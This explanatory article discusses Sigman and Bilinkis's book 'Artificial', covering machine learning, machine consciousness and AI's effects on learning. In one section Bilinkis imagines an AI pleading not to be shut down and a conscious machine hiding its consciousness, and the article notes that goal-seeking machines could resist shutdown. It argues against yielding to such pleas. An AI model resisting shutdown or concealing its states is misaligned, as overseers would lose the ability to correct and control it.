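# Mariano Sigman and the book "Artificial" on artificial intelligence and human thought

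## The authors and their book

Mariano Sigman is an Argentine neuroscientist who writes popular books about the mind. In 2023 he and Santiago Bilinkis, an Argentine entrepreneur and technology writer, published *Artificial: La nueva inteligencia y el contorno de lo humano* ("The new intelligence and the outline of the human"), an introduction to artificial intelligence for Spanish-speaking readers. It came out within a year of 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. They explain how machines learn, ask whether machines might come to think or feel, and consider how AI could affect schools, jobs, mental health and war. Sigman came to the subject from scientific research and Bilinkis from business, and their concerns sometimes differ when they speak separately.

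### Sigman

Sigman earned his first degree in physics at the University of Buenos Aires and his doctorate in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in New York, then did postdoctoral research in cognitive science at the Collège de France in Paris. He went on to found the Integrative Neuroscience Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires and, in 2014, a second laboratory at Torcuato Di Tella University. These details come from MUNTREF's *Mariano Sigman*, a biography on the site of an Argentine university's centre for art and science, where he has directed several projects. His research later moved towards teaching. According to IMBES's *Mariano Sigman*, he runs many of his projects in schools and has been extending his work on children's cognitive development through One Laptop Per Child, a scheme that gives pupils cheap computers.

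General readers are more likely to know Sigman from his TED talks or from *The Secret Life of the Mind*, an international bestseller according to Pan Macmillan's *Mariano Sigman*. The year before *Artificial*, he published *El poder de las palabras* ("The power of words"). In *Hemos convertido tratarnos mal en un hábito*, Martínez (2022) interviewed him about the book's main idea, that adult brains stay more malleable than people think and that words can change them.

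Biographies of Sigman usually say that he was a director of the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost 607 million euros. Martínez calls him the project's director, while Pan Macmillan calls him one of several. The MUNTREF biography has the narrowest version, in which he directs the project's "Decision making program", and that seems the most believable. A booklet that the Human Brain Project published in its final phase lists Katrin Amunts as scientific director. No project document that gives Sigman any post has come to light. He probably led a part of the programme concerned with decisions but did not run the whole, at least not in its last years.

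### A computer that listens for psychosis

In a study that bears directly on AI, Sigman and his colleagues used a computer to look for signs of coming illness in the way people talk. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015), which has Sigman among its ten authors, reports on 34 people aged 14 to 27. All had sought help and had mild symptoms that put them at high risk of psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that marks schizophrenia. Each gave an open-ended interview of about an hour, and the researchers then assessed them every three months for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis, the first after 3 months and the last after 16.

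The analysis used only the transcripts. A program gave every word a list of several hundred numbers, worked out from which words tend to occur together in a large collection of educational texts, so that words of related meaning got similar lists. (The technique, latent semantic analysis, is older and much simpler than the large language models behind ChatGPT, though those also turn words into lists of numbers learned from text.) Averaging the lists of all the words in a phrase gives one list, L, for the phrase. The coherence between a phrase and the next is then

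cos(Lᵢ, Lᵢ₊₁),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as the phrases have less to do with each other. The researchers kept three measures per person: the lowest coherence anywhere in the interview, which is the speaker's sharpest jump; the number of words in the longest phrase; and how often the speaker used words such as "which" and "that".

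The three measures place each person at a point in three-dimensional space. The researchers drew the smallest convex shape that contained the points for all 29 people who had stayed well, and found that the five who fell ill all lay outside it. They reported an accuracy of 100%. Their best result using clinicians' ratings was 79%, with three of the five cases missed and four false alarms among the other 29 people.

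That 79% is a weak benchmark, because predicting that nobody would fall ill would have been right for 29 of the 34 people, or 85%.

The 100% figure is even more doubtful. Bedi and colleagues warned that it might be too high, because they had too few cases to set aside a separate group for testing. Instead they used cross-validation, in which they left out one person at a time, drew the shape around the remaining healthy people, and checked whether the missing person fell inside it. They do not mention that this procedure, as they describe it, cannot give a perfect score. Each corner of the shape is a person who stayed well. When that person is left out and the shape is redrawn, he or she falls outside it, which counts as a prediction of psychosis. The 100% presumably refers to the shape drawn around all 29 healthy people at once. That separation is still interesting, since in their tests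 chance alone would have produced it less than 5% of the time, but it describes 34 people whose outcomes were already known and is little evidence of how well the method would work on a new patient.

Later research has supported the idea, but not the perfect accuracy. In *LANGUAGE DISTURBANCE AS A PREDICTOR OF PSYCHOSIS ONSET IN YOUTH*, Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), a team that included several of the original researchers but not Sigman, set out to check the result on interviews from an earlier study by a different group. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, a review from 2022, cites a study of high-risk people in which the accuracy on test data was 79%. The warning signs included lower coherence, as in 2015, and rarer use of possessive pronouns, which had played no part in the 2015 result. *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*,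 a systematic review from 2025, covers five studies of psychosis, including the one by Bedi and colleagues. In all five, people who later fell ill already spoke differently at the start, but the differences that mattered varied between studies, as did the statistics and follow-up periods.

This is decent evidence that speech carries an early signal, but it only weakly supports any particular test. A test is still needed, because most people whom today's clinical interviews place at very high risk never develop psychosis, according to *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, from December 2025. *Artificial* also discusses early diagnosis, in its pages on psychology, as a possible use of conversational AI.

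### Bilinkis

Bilinkis trained as an economist at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. Hadad (2026) recounts in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros* that in 1997 he co-founded Officenet, an office-supplies company that operated in Argentina and Brazil until the multinational Staples bought it. He later attended Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school devoted to fast-moving technologies. He now explains technology full time. On his personal website, *Santiago Bilinkis*, he says he gives about 60 corporate talks a year and has more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers. He calls himself a communicator and entrepreneur, and does not present himself as an AI researcher.

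Santiago Bilinkis had written two books before *Artificial*, and by his own account his view of technology changed between them. In a 2023 episode of the Multiverses podcast, *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled having been "very optimistic" about how technology was going to change life in 2014, the year of *Pasaje al futuro* ("Passage to the future"). Then he noticed companies using algorithms and personal data to get people to act against their own interests. He said he could see the symptom everywhere, in people looking at their screens instead of at one another. So his second book, *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* ("Guide to surviving the present", 2019), was about living with algorithms that can predict people's reactions and pick the stimulus that will steer them.

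ChatGPT came next. Bilinkis did not think the underlying model was so different from its predecessors, but it mattered to him that ordinary people could now talk to it. He estimated at the time that 80% of Latin Americans had never tried it, and he spoke of a tidal wave that most people did not see coming. Asked whether people should be worried or excited, he said both, and compared the moment to queuing for a roller coaster. *Artificial* makes most sense as a book for the 80% who had never tried ChatGPT.

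### The book

Penguin Random House published *Artificial* in Spain and Latin America in 2023 under its Debate imprint. The US edition, a 232-page paperback, followed on 20 February 2024. The two authors read the audiobook. They tell readers that they did not use ChatGPT to write the book. When Martínez Ron (2023) asked Sigman whether an AI could have written such a book, he answered that it could not yet. He saw nothing that would prevent it one day, but did not know whether that was two, five or ten years away.

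The book has a short prologue, eleven chapters, an epilogue and a glossary for terms such as "prompt", the instruction a person gives to a language model. It opens with the death of the British mathematician Alan Turing in June 1954 and his wartime work on breaking German codes. The authors use this history to argue that, although people now tend to think of AI as opposed to the human, its first embryonic project grew out of an urgent attempt to save humanity from destroying itself.

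Miranda Baires (2025), in *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, a review in a Salvadoran academic journal, goes through the rest of the book in order, and the page numbers of the quotations show roughly where each topic appears. The early history includes Eliza, the program with which Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychotherapist in 1966. By page 27 the authors have reached neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Around page 60 they ask what happens to humans once something surpasses them in intelligence, and about ten pages later they give practical advice on talking to a chatbot. In the chapter on education, "Terremoto educativo" ("Educational earthquake"), they warn about "cognitive sedentarism", the loss of abilities that people stop using because machines do the work. Employment follows at about page 120 and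 psychology at about page 140.

The authors then turn to darker subjects: military uses of AI, conflict between states, and the possibility of a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Chapter 11, "Entre la utopía y la distopía" ("Between utopia and dystopia"), includes the claim that machines will some day be the most intelligent species on the planet and will set the rules, and the epilogue is about extinction.

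The blurbs for *Artificial* give little hint of how chapter 11 goes. In the blurb for the American edition, Sigman and Bilinkis are cautious but "anything but pessimistic", and the question is what humanity will do with "this Aladdin's lamp". The audiobook blurb (Sigman and Bilinkis, 2023) is less cheerful. The choice there is between Aladdin's lamp and Pandora's box, and another question is whether people are walking along the edge of a precipice. Both blurbs end with the hope that the challenge will bring out the best in humanity.

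Academic reviewers have warmly recommended the book to general readers and to teachers and students of journalism, and have disputed very little in it. Miranda Baires calls it an excellent introduction, clear without lacking rigour, and likes how it draws on philosophy, economics and literature to discuss a technical subject. Miranda Baires makes no real criticism, retells the authors' claims without testing them, and gives a single paragraph to everything after the pages on psychology, which is about a third of the book.

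The review also contains two errors that could mislead a newcomer. Miranda Baires writes of Turing "and his Enigma machine", but Enigma was the German cipher machine, and Turing helped to design the equipment that broke it. She also says the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2015, but the match took place in March 2016. These errors may not come from the book.

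Sigman has left little public record on AI since then. Martínez Ron interviewed him in Madrid when the book had just come out, and the Spanish newspaper *elDiario.es* published the interview on 19 October 2023. In 2025 he spoke in Medellín, Colombia, at the Hay Festival event *Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte* (2025), where the organisers still billed *Artificial* as his new book. No interview, column, talk or book of his on AI from 2026 has come to light. Bilinkis discussed the dangers of AI on an Argentine podcast in November 2026, but he was giving his own view, and it is unclear whether Sigman would now say the same.

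## How machines learn, and whether they think or feel

Sigman and Bilinkis base their account of learning on neural networks, which consist of many connected numerical units. Training sets the strength of each connection. They explain that people supply the value function (*función de valor*), the measure the machine must maximise, and "once we tell it the what, the AI finds the how" (p. 27, quoted by Miranda Baires).

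A neural network learns by repeating a loop. The network produces an answer, and a formula scores it. The training program then calculates, for every connection, whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would have improved the score. It makes all these small changes and goes on to the next example.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, goes through this loop with vast amounts of text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns each possible next word a probability. Suppose the passage is "She filled the kettle and put it on the", and the next word is "stove". Programmers usually turn the value function upside down and call it a loss, which training tries to make small:

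loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If p is 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among five equally likely words. Training adjusts the connections until p reaches 0.5. The loss is then 0.69, which is like choosing between two words. The pressure to raise the score of "stove" is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 along the way, and large errors get the strongest correction. Getting that far takes many examples, because each step changes the connections only a little and the same connections have to serve for every other sentence.

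The authors' slogan leaves out some human work. People also choose the network's design and the text it learns from, and companies usually train a chatbot further on people's ratings of its answers. The "what" can also poorly represent what people want, which is one source of the dangers the authors discuss later.

### Three routes, and a program that taught itself

In a talk to business people about a year after ChatGPT came out, Bilinkis compared machine learning with human learning and named three ways to learn, with examples reported by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. One is study. A machine given millions of X-rays and diagnoses may learn to spot injuries that a human would miss. Another is trial and error, as when TikTok shows a user different videos until it has learned the person's tastes. On the Multiverses podcast, Bilinkis said this takes three or four days of fairly random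 videos, during which the app records what the person watches, skips and shares. The third is extrapolation, which means applying knowledge from one field to another.

Study corresponds to supervised learning, and trial and error to reinforcement learning, both standard kinds of training. Extrapolation is more a result that training sometimes produces than a separate method. On the podcast, Bilinkis and his host marvelled that ChatGPT had picked up arithmetic even though nobody had programmed it in.

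He was less accurate about the field's history, telling the business audience that it had made no advances for more than 70 years, until machines began to learn around 2015. But Frank Rosenblatt was training a simple neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and *Artificial* describes work on neural networks during the Cold War. The book also explains the later surge better. In Miranda Baires's summary, graphics chips allowed many calculations to be done at once, and the internet supplied enormous amounts of data.

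DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows how much a program can learn by trial and error. It started with the rules of a game such as chess or Go and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its value function was the result of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move it searched through continuations, using its network to choose which ones to examine. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so training adjusted the network to favour those moves and to predict the winner correctly. The improved network then made the search better in the next game.

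### Whether a pupil can surpass its teacher

On page 55, Sigman and Bilinkis reject as a fallacy the common intuition that machines cannot become more intelligent than humans because humans designed and trained them. They argue that pupils can surpass their teachers, and that neural networks can distinguish features that people cannot and learn things that nobody has taught them.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the intuition that a machine cannot surpass its makers. It outplayed both them and the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. It could do so because the rules, rather than a human expert, determined who won each game.

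Bilinkis's X-ray example is less clear-cut. If the value function rewards agreement with doctors' diagnoses, it penalizes a machine for finding a fracture the doctors missed. The machine might still beat the average doctor, because mistakes that vary from one doctor to the next tend to cancel out over millions of cases. To correct a mistake that all the doctors share, it needs to be trained on more accurate diagnoses, such as those based on what surgeons found when they operated.

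Mathematics is more like Go. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so training can reward a correct proof that no human has seen. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The authors were right that the abilities of human makers do not limit what a machine can do. Their argument is weaker where human opinion is the only way to judge an answer, as it more or less is for the quality of a poem.

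Bilinkis argued more broadly on the podcast that people have already built machines that move faster, see further and remember more than they do. He knew of nothing in physics that would prevent the same with intelligence. This is a decent reason to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is possible, but it doesn't show when AGI would arrive. Bilinkis thought it might take five years or fifty. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce another leap like ChatGPT, and suspected that giving machines bodies might. Models have since improved enormously without bodies, but part of the gain came from new training methods, so he was at least partly right to doubt that more data and computing power would be enough.

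### Hallucination and the training date

Sigman and Bilinkis's list of chatbot faults includes hallucinations, which are false statements that an LLM makes up and presents as fact, and knowledge that stops at the date of training. Both follow from the way the models learn. The formula −ln p has no term for truth, and an invented book title may be a very probable continuation of a sentence, while an odd but true fact may be an improbable one. The models' knowledge stops at the training date because their connections stop changing when training ends.

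The training date matters much less now than it did in 2023. An LLM's connections remain fixed between rounds of training, but chatbots can search the web and add what they find to the text they are processing, which lets them discuss this morning's news. They can also check claims against search results. This reduces hallucination but doesn't end it, because a model can misread a page or rely on an inaccurate one.

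Sigman's advice on this is still sound. He told Martínez Ron that GPT is not a provider of truths, and that users need to know what it can and cannot offer. Bilinkis went further in his business talk and called ChatGPT an incredibly coherent machine with no real knowledge. That claim is harder to defend now, because a system that can prove a new theorem knows some mathematics in any practical sense, even if it may not understand mathematics as a person does.

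### Sigman's comparison with the brain

Martínez Ron asked Sigman whether the danger was that machines would take things too literally. Sigman thought this could be offset, because the new neural networks do not really work like programs. He said they contain coexisting rules and are very similar to the brain in this way. For example, a hungry person wants to eat but knows not to steal someone else's food.

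He did not explain in the interview how a brain settles such a conflict. The answer in his own research is that the rules compete. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011), which Sigman co-wrote, sets out a theory of how the brain strings single operations together into a train of thought. The title refers to an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936, which solves problems by reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules.

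The theory starts from experiments on simple decisions. Monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported the direction of movement by looking that way. Certain neurons fired faster as the evidence built up, and their firing rose more steeply when more of the dots moved together. The monkey moved its eyes once the firing reached a fixed threshold. Sigman and his co-authors propose that the brain picks its next mental step in the same way. Groups of neurons act as if-then rules. Each group gathers support from what the person is perceiving and remembering, and the first to reach the threshold determines the next step. That step may be to move the body, shift attention or change what is in memory, and then the process repeats.

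Kaj Sotala (2019) explains the theory in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* with the example of multiplying 12 by 13 in one's head. One step multiplies 12 by 10 and stores 120. Another multiplies 12 by 3 and stores 36. With both numbers in memory, the rule for adding them wins the next competition among rules and produces 156.

Enormous numbers of neurons work at the same time within each step, but the steps happen slowly, one after another. Sigman's group sees an advantage in this. Neurons are noisy, and in a long calculation later steps amplify early errors. If the competition within each step has to end in a single winner, the brain discards much of the noise before the next step begins.

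A follow-up paper, *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013), describes a simulated network that counts from one number to another. The network keeps the current count and the stopping point as two variables, and adds one to the count until they match. To store a value, it briefly strengthens the connection between a "pointer" neuron and the neurons for a number, and the link fades within a few hundred milliseconds. The researchers, who again included Sigman, offered this as a proof of concept. They set all the parameters by hand and left for later the question of how a brain would learn them.

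Sigman shares the credit for these ideas. In slides from a 2006 lecture, available on the Collège de France website, his co-author Stanislas Dehaene already attributed to Turing the view that people are aware of only one mental object at a time and carry out complex operations as a conscious series of elementary ones.

LLMs have a loosely similar rhythm, although both papers predate them. An LLM does many calculations in parallel to produce one word, adds the word to the text, and starts again from the longer text. A model that writes down 120 and 36 before adding them uses its own text much as a person uses memory.

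The differences are large, though. In their 2022 paper *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that humans have several internal languages, including ones for mathematics, music and shapes, and that these depend on brain circuits distinct from the classical language areas. If they are right, human reasoning does not develop from language the way an LLM's abilities develop from training on text. A brain also keeps learning all day, while an LLM's connections stay fixed between rounds of training. Hunger comes from a body that needs food, and an LLM has no obvious equivalent of such a body.

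These differences don't prove that LLMs cannot think. Bilinkis pointed out on the podcast that people gained little from imitating birds and learned to fly well only once they understood the physics of flight, using machines that look nothing like birds. But the differences do weaken Sigman's reassurance, which relied on similarity. His example is not very reassuring anyway, because hungry people sometimes do steal. A network can contain both a good rule and a bad one, and in his own theory its behavior depends on which one prevails.

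### Agency without a god

Sigman told Martínez Ron that AI, unlike other technologies, has a certain autonomy. It makes its own decisions within the frame that people have programmed, whereas a pencil does not decide to write and a bomb does not decide to go off. This gives AI something we recognise as a "sense of agency". Many of its decisions also involve an observation about itself, he said, and in this it begins to resemble the human intellect. But he objected to treating AI as a god, because people have to judge whether its decisions are worth anything.

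The phrase "sense of agency" is a little misleading, because psychologists use it for the feeling of controlling one's actions. Sigman was talking about decisions, so he probably meant only that AI behaves in a way that people recognise as agency. If so, his claim was modest in 2023 and is easy to accept now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

A system can have some of the properties of intelligence, agency and consciousness without having all three. AlphaZero is very good at solving a certain kind of problem, so it has intelligence, and it chooses moves in pursuit of a goal, so it has a narrow sort of agency. Neither shows that it has experiences. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, under which a system is conscious if there is something it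 is like to be that system. At least to begin with, this is a separate question from what the system can do.

Sigman does not appear to have said directly whether a machine could be conscious. His remark about AI observing itself comes closest, but a program can monitor its own work without feeling anything. His paper *The human Turing machine* is closely related to the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once. Scientific American has presented that theory as the clearest scientific expression of the assumption that truly intelligent machines will be sentient. But someone can accept a theory of how human brains work without extending it to computers, so the paper's link to the theory does not show that Sigman expects conscious machines.

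The theory also has a powerful rival, integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure. Under this theory, even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel next to nothing. According to another article in Scientific American, the two dominant theories reach opposite conclusions about machines.

### A machine that asks to stay on

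Bilinkis has been much more willing to speculate. On the podcast he suggested that consciousness might appear in computers before superhuman intelligence does, since many animals are conscious and less intelligent than humans. He imagined a computer that asks people not to turn it off, because it loves being here and is not sure it will still be itself when someone turns it on again. He asked whether people would respect that or shut the machine down because it might one day be smarter than they are. He thought those first encounters would be crucial, partly because a conscious machine that saw humans as a threat might hide its consciousness. He also saw some sense in saying "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT, because people may not notice when consciousness starts to emerge.

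Bilinkis also said he could not conceive of AGI without consciousness, but that superintelligence without consciousness already exists in machines that calculate square roots. This is an unusual use of "superintelligence", which normally means intelligence far beyond that of humans in almost every field. His host disagreed about AGI and could imagine something like a calculator that answers any question and has no desires. Bilinkis gave no argument against this, and his view seems to rest on thinking of an AGI as a being from the outset.

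He thinks a superintelligence without feelings would probably be more dangerous than one with them, because sentience "gives you someone to talk to", and nobody can plead with an atomic bomb. But LLMs already change their answers when people give them reasons, whether or not they feel anything, and a conscious enemy can refuse to listen.

Bilinkis also hoped that an AGI would feel attached to humanity as its parent, much as former colonies keep a special link with the countries that ruled them. He said this comparison is also in the book, and admitted that he might be naive. Two of his examples, Argentina and the United States, fought wars of independence against those countries.

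In August 2026, Parolari (2026) reported in *Puede que estemos construyendo algo más que chatbots* that a group of researchers on consciousness and AI see no proof that ChatGPT, Claude or any other current model feels anything. The researchers also know of no evident technical barrier to building a machine that one day could. Their assessment is consistent with Bilinkis's view that a computer could be conscious, but it does not support his belief that general intelligence would bring consciousness with it.

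Seth is more sceptical. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and the "biological naturalism" of his title is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. If that view is correct, an AGI could match people at every intellectual task without having any experiences, and making computers more intelligent would never produce the machine that Bilinkis imagines. The disagreement is about whether the right computation is enough for consciousness or whether consciousness requires something alive, and no existing experiment settles that.

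The plea itself would be poor evidence. Handley (2026), in *¿La inteligencia artificial puede tener conciencia?*, makes the general point that a machine can respond as if it were suffering without being conscious. The philosopher Raphaël Millière said much the same in Nautilus' *Does an AI’s Ability to Talk Mean It’s Conscious?* about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had looked for consciousness in the answers of the company's language model LaMDA. One can put the problem in terms of odds:

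odds after the plea = odds before × P(plea if conscious) / P(plea if not conscious).

LLMs learn from text that includes many stories in which people and robots beg for their lives. A model that feels nothing could therefore be about as likely to plead not to be switched off as one that has feelings. If so, a plea barely changes the odds that the model feels anything. A machine with goals would also have a reason to resist being switched off, whether or not it had feelings, because it cannot pursue a goal while it is off. A calm denial of consciousness would be equally weak evidence, since a company can train a model to give one.

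So Bilinkis's question has to be about what people should do when they cannot tell. Politeness takes almost no effort. A rule against switching off any machine that produces an objection would be very burdensome, and it would give control to any program that could produce one. Whoever turns off an LLM can at least take the easy precaution of saving its connection strengths and the conversation, so that they can later restart it exactly where it stopped.

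## What AI does to thought, education and creative work

Sigman and Bilinkis base their warning about cognitive sedentarism (*sedentarismo cognitivo*) on the claim that people lose abilities they don't use. AI can now do a lot of mental work, and people tend to hand work over when they can. But some abilities support nearly all other thinking. On page 105, which Miranda Baires quotes, Sigman and Bilinkis list concentration, reading, good use of language, and logical and mathematical thought. They conclude that people should keep practicing these even when a machine could do the job.

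Bilinkis accepted on the Multiverses podcast that people can do without some abilities. Schools need not teach children to light a fire with sticks and stones, for example, because nobody is going to run out of matches. But he said that losing writing and critical thought would leave people as helpless as a modern city-dweller dropped into the world of 10,000 years ago, who he thought would last about a week. At La Nación's business event he made the stronger claim that people lose abilities every time they delegate something to a technology. But, as his podcast host pointed out, writing took over some of the work of memory and also let people compose texts that no oral tradition could have produced.

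Bilinkis credits Sigman, a keen cyclist, with an analogy for telling good help from bad. A car takes people faster and farther than walking, but someone who drives everywhere loses something important. A bicycle is also faster than walking and goes farther, but the rider still has to pedal. (Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, had long before called the computer a bicycle for the mind, but he meant how far it could take people, not the exercise.) Bilinkis added a comparison with mountaineers, who may accept an oxygen tank but not a helicopter to the summit.

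A better test than effort alone is whether people still do the part of a task that trains the ability they want to keep. A student who spends an hour correcting a chatbot's essay is practising editing, not composing. It also matters whether people can check the machine's work. Forgetting long division does little harm because calculators are reliable, but someone who cannot follow an argument will not notice when a chatbot's argument is bad.

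Bilinkis expected most people to choose the car. During the podcast, he looked out of his window in Buenos Aires and saw cars going by but no bicycles. He worried most about poor children in Argentina, some of whom he said know only 200 words and so have few words with which to form complex thoughts. That figure can't be right for school-age children, since most children pass it at about age two, but his concern doesn't depend on it.

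*Artificial* puts some of the blame on an approach to schooling that treats pupils and parents as customers who need entertaining, in a passage quoted by Pastorino (2024) in *Sedentarismo intelectual y crisis educativa en tiempos de Inteligencia Artificial*. The authors fear that schools will stop teaching children to sit for three hours with something difficult. Pastorino, a Uruguayan philosopher, thinks ChatGPT has amplified an older crisis, because students were already getting by on other people's summaries and YouTube videos. If he is right, a fall in students' abilities since 2022 would not by itself be evidence against AI.

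### Experiments on students

One way round this problem is to compare tasks AI can easily do with tasks it can't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spent on mathematics word problems, which chatbots could solve, with the time they spent on graph problems, which were harder to hand over. Before ChatGPT came out, high school and college students were if anything becoming slightly slower on the word problems relative to the graph problems. Afterwards older students spent sharply less time on the word problems, and the gap kept growing for nearly three years. A general decline in effort should have affected both kinds of problem. According to *PAUSE* (2026), which appears to summarise the same research, the data cover 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years, and students later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained.

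People do hand over mental work to AI, at least for homework. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) hypothesizes a spiral in which students who delegate a task get worse at it and then need the AI more. The researchers did find that students did not become more careful users as they advanced through their studies.

The evidence about the brain comes mainly from a much-debated experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used an LLM, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Over three sessions, the LLM group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. For a fourth session, 18 people came back and switched conditions.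 Those who had been using the LLM now wrote without help and showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. The researchers warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt".

Only the fourth session tests anything like cognitive sedentarism, since using an ability less during a task is not evidence that it has weakened. That session is also the weakest part of the study, because the former LLM users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment. They may have lacked practice at the task rather than lost an ability.

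Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it would have needed roughly 100, still nearly twice what Kosmyna's team had. The critics also object that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how it corrected for chance findings, and that it reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in different places. Their most interesting point is that if handing work to a tool weakened memory in general, the search-engine group should have shown some impairment, but its members quoted their essays as well as the people with no tools did.

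A larger experiment gives better evidence, because it tested what students had learned. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly varied the help each class had during practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

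The table gives average scores out of 1. The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, but the students who used it did not think they had learned less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores unchanged, yet its users believed they had done better in the exam. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 under a milder title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which fits the results better.

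The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that question themselves, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors, by far the more common kind, made no clear difference to exam scores, and the researchers think the students were using the chatbot as a crutch. Better models may not solve the problem, because current ones would get nearly all of these exercises right, which makes it more tempting to ask for the answer.

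Other studies have found that AI helps students. The meta-analysis *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* found an average gain in cognitive outcomes of 0.604 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical student above about 73% of those who learned without AI. Studies with large samples still showed a substantial average effect of 0.547, but those with small samples reported 1.216, a pattern that often arises when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Gains were also larger on tests the researchers had written themselves than on standardized ones.

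Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure learning. GPT Base looks like a success if they measure work done with the chatbot, but a failure if they measure performance on a later exam without it. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because in another randomized experiment undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored higher on tests taken without it, and the advantage remained a week later. AI can probably help people who use it to understand something and harm those who use it just to finish an exercise.

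None of these experiments shows that anyone permanently lost an ability. The Turkish students took each exam straight after practising, and the ones who did badly had learned less to begin with. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the length of a study made no significant difference to the results, but this tells us little about lasting loss because studies of this kind are seldom long. To detect such loss, researchers would have to start with people who already have a skill, follow them for years with and without AI, and then test them unaided. They would also want to see how quickly the skill came back with practice. Aviation may be the best precedent. Bastani and colleagues note that American regulators recommended that pilots use the autopilot less because they had come to rely on it too much.

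Never acquiring an ability is at least as bad for a child as losing it. The authors' warning is therefore most justified in schools, although "sedentarism" is a slightly misleading word for what happens there.

### Advice for schools

The book suggests three ways for schools to use AI. Teachers can have it write in the voice of a character, so that a class might read about the French Revolution as told by a Parisian baker. They can have it connect a subject with what their pupils already care about. And schools can recover the value of asking good questions. The first two seem sensible if the teacher checks for hallucinations, but they mostly make lessons more appealing, and the authors themselves complain about schools that put entertainment first. Their advice is consistent with that complaint only if the appealing material leads pupils to something difficult.

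The authors forecast on page 68 that learning to give a chatbot good instructions would soon become a fundamental skill. A few pages later they add that knowing what to ask is not enough, and that the answer improves with the information the user supplies. The second point has held up better. Newer models are good at interpreting clumsy prompts and can write better ones on request, so special wording matters less than it did in 2023. They still lack any facts about a user's situation that nobody has given them.

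The Turkish experiment supports the forecast, but prompting may matter more as a skill for teachers than for students. GPT Base and GPT Tutor were the same model with different prompts, and changing the prompt was enough to remove a 17% fall in exam scores. The students never saw those prompts, which relied on their teachers' knowledge of the problems and of the mistakes students make.

Bilinkis had hopes for AI tutors too. He told his podcast host that the biggest problem in education was the lack of personalization. A teacher with 20 pupils gives the same lesson to one who is bored, one who is lost and one who is just keeping up, whereas an individual tutor could adapt to each. But he worried that the tutor would be on the same phone as TikTok, which he compared to sending a child to a junk-food restaurant to buy carrots. Asked whether AI would narrow or widen the gap between pupils, he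 said he didn't know. In Turkey, both versions of GPT-4 narrowed the spread of scores during practice, but the effect disappeared in the exam.

### The sparring partner and the slave

Sigman recommends talking with a chatbot as Socrates talked with people. "When you want to think about something, you need an interlocutor," he told Martínez Ron, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested the term "sparring partner". Someone who argues with GPT may find the right questions or come across an idea worth adopting, even if the chatbot is not a reliable source of truth.

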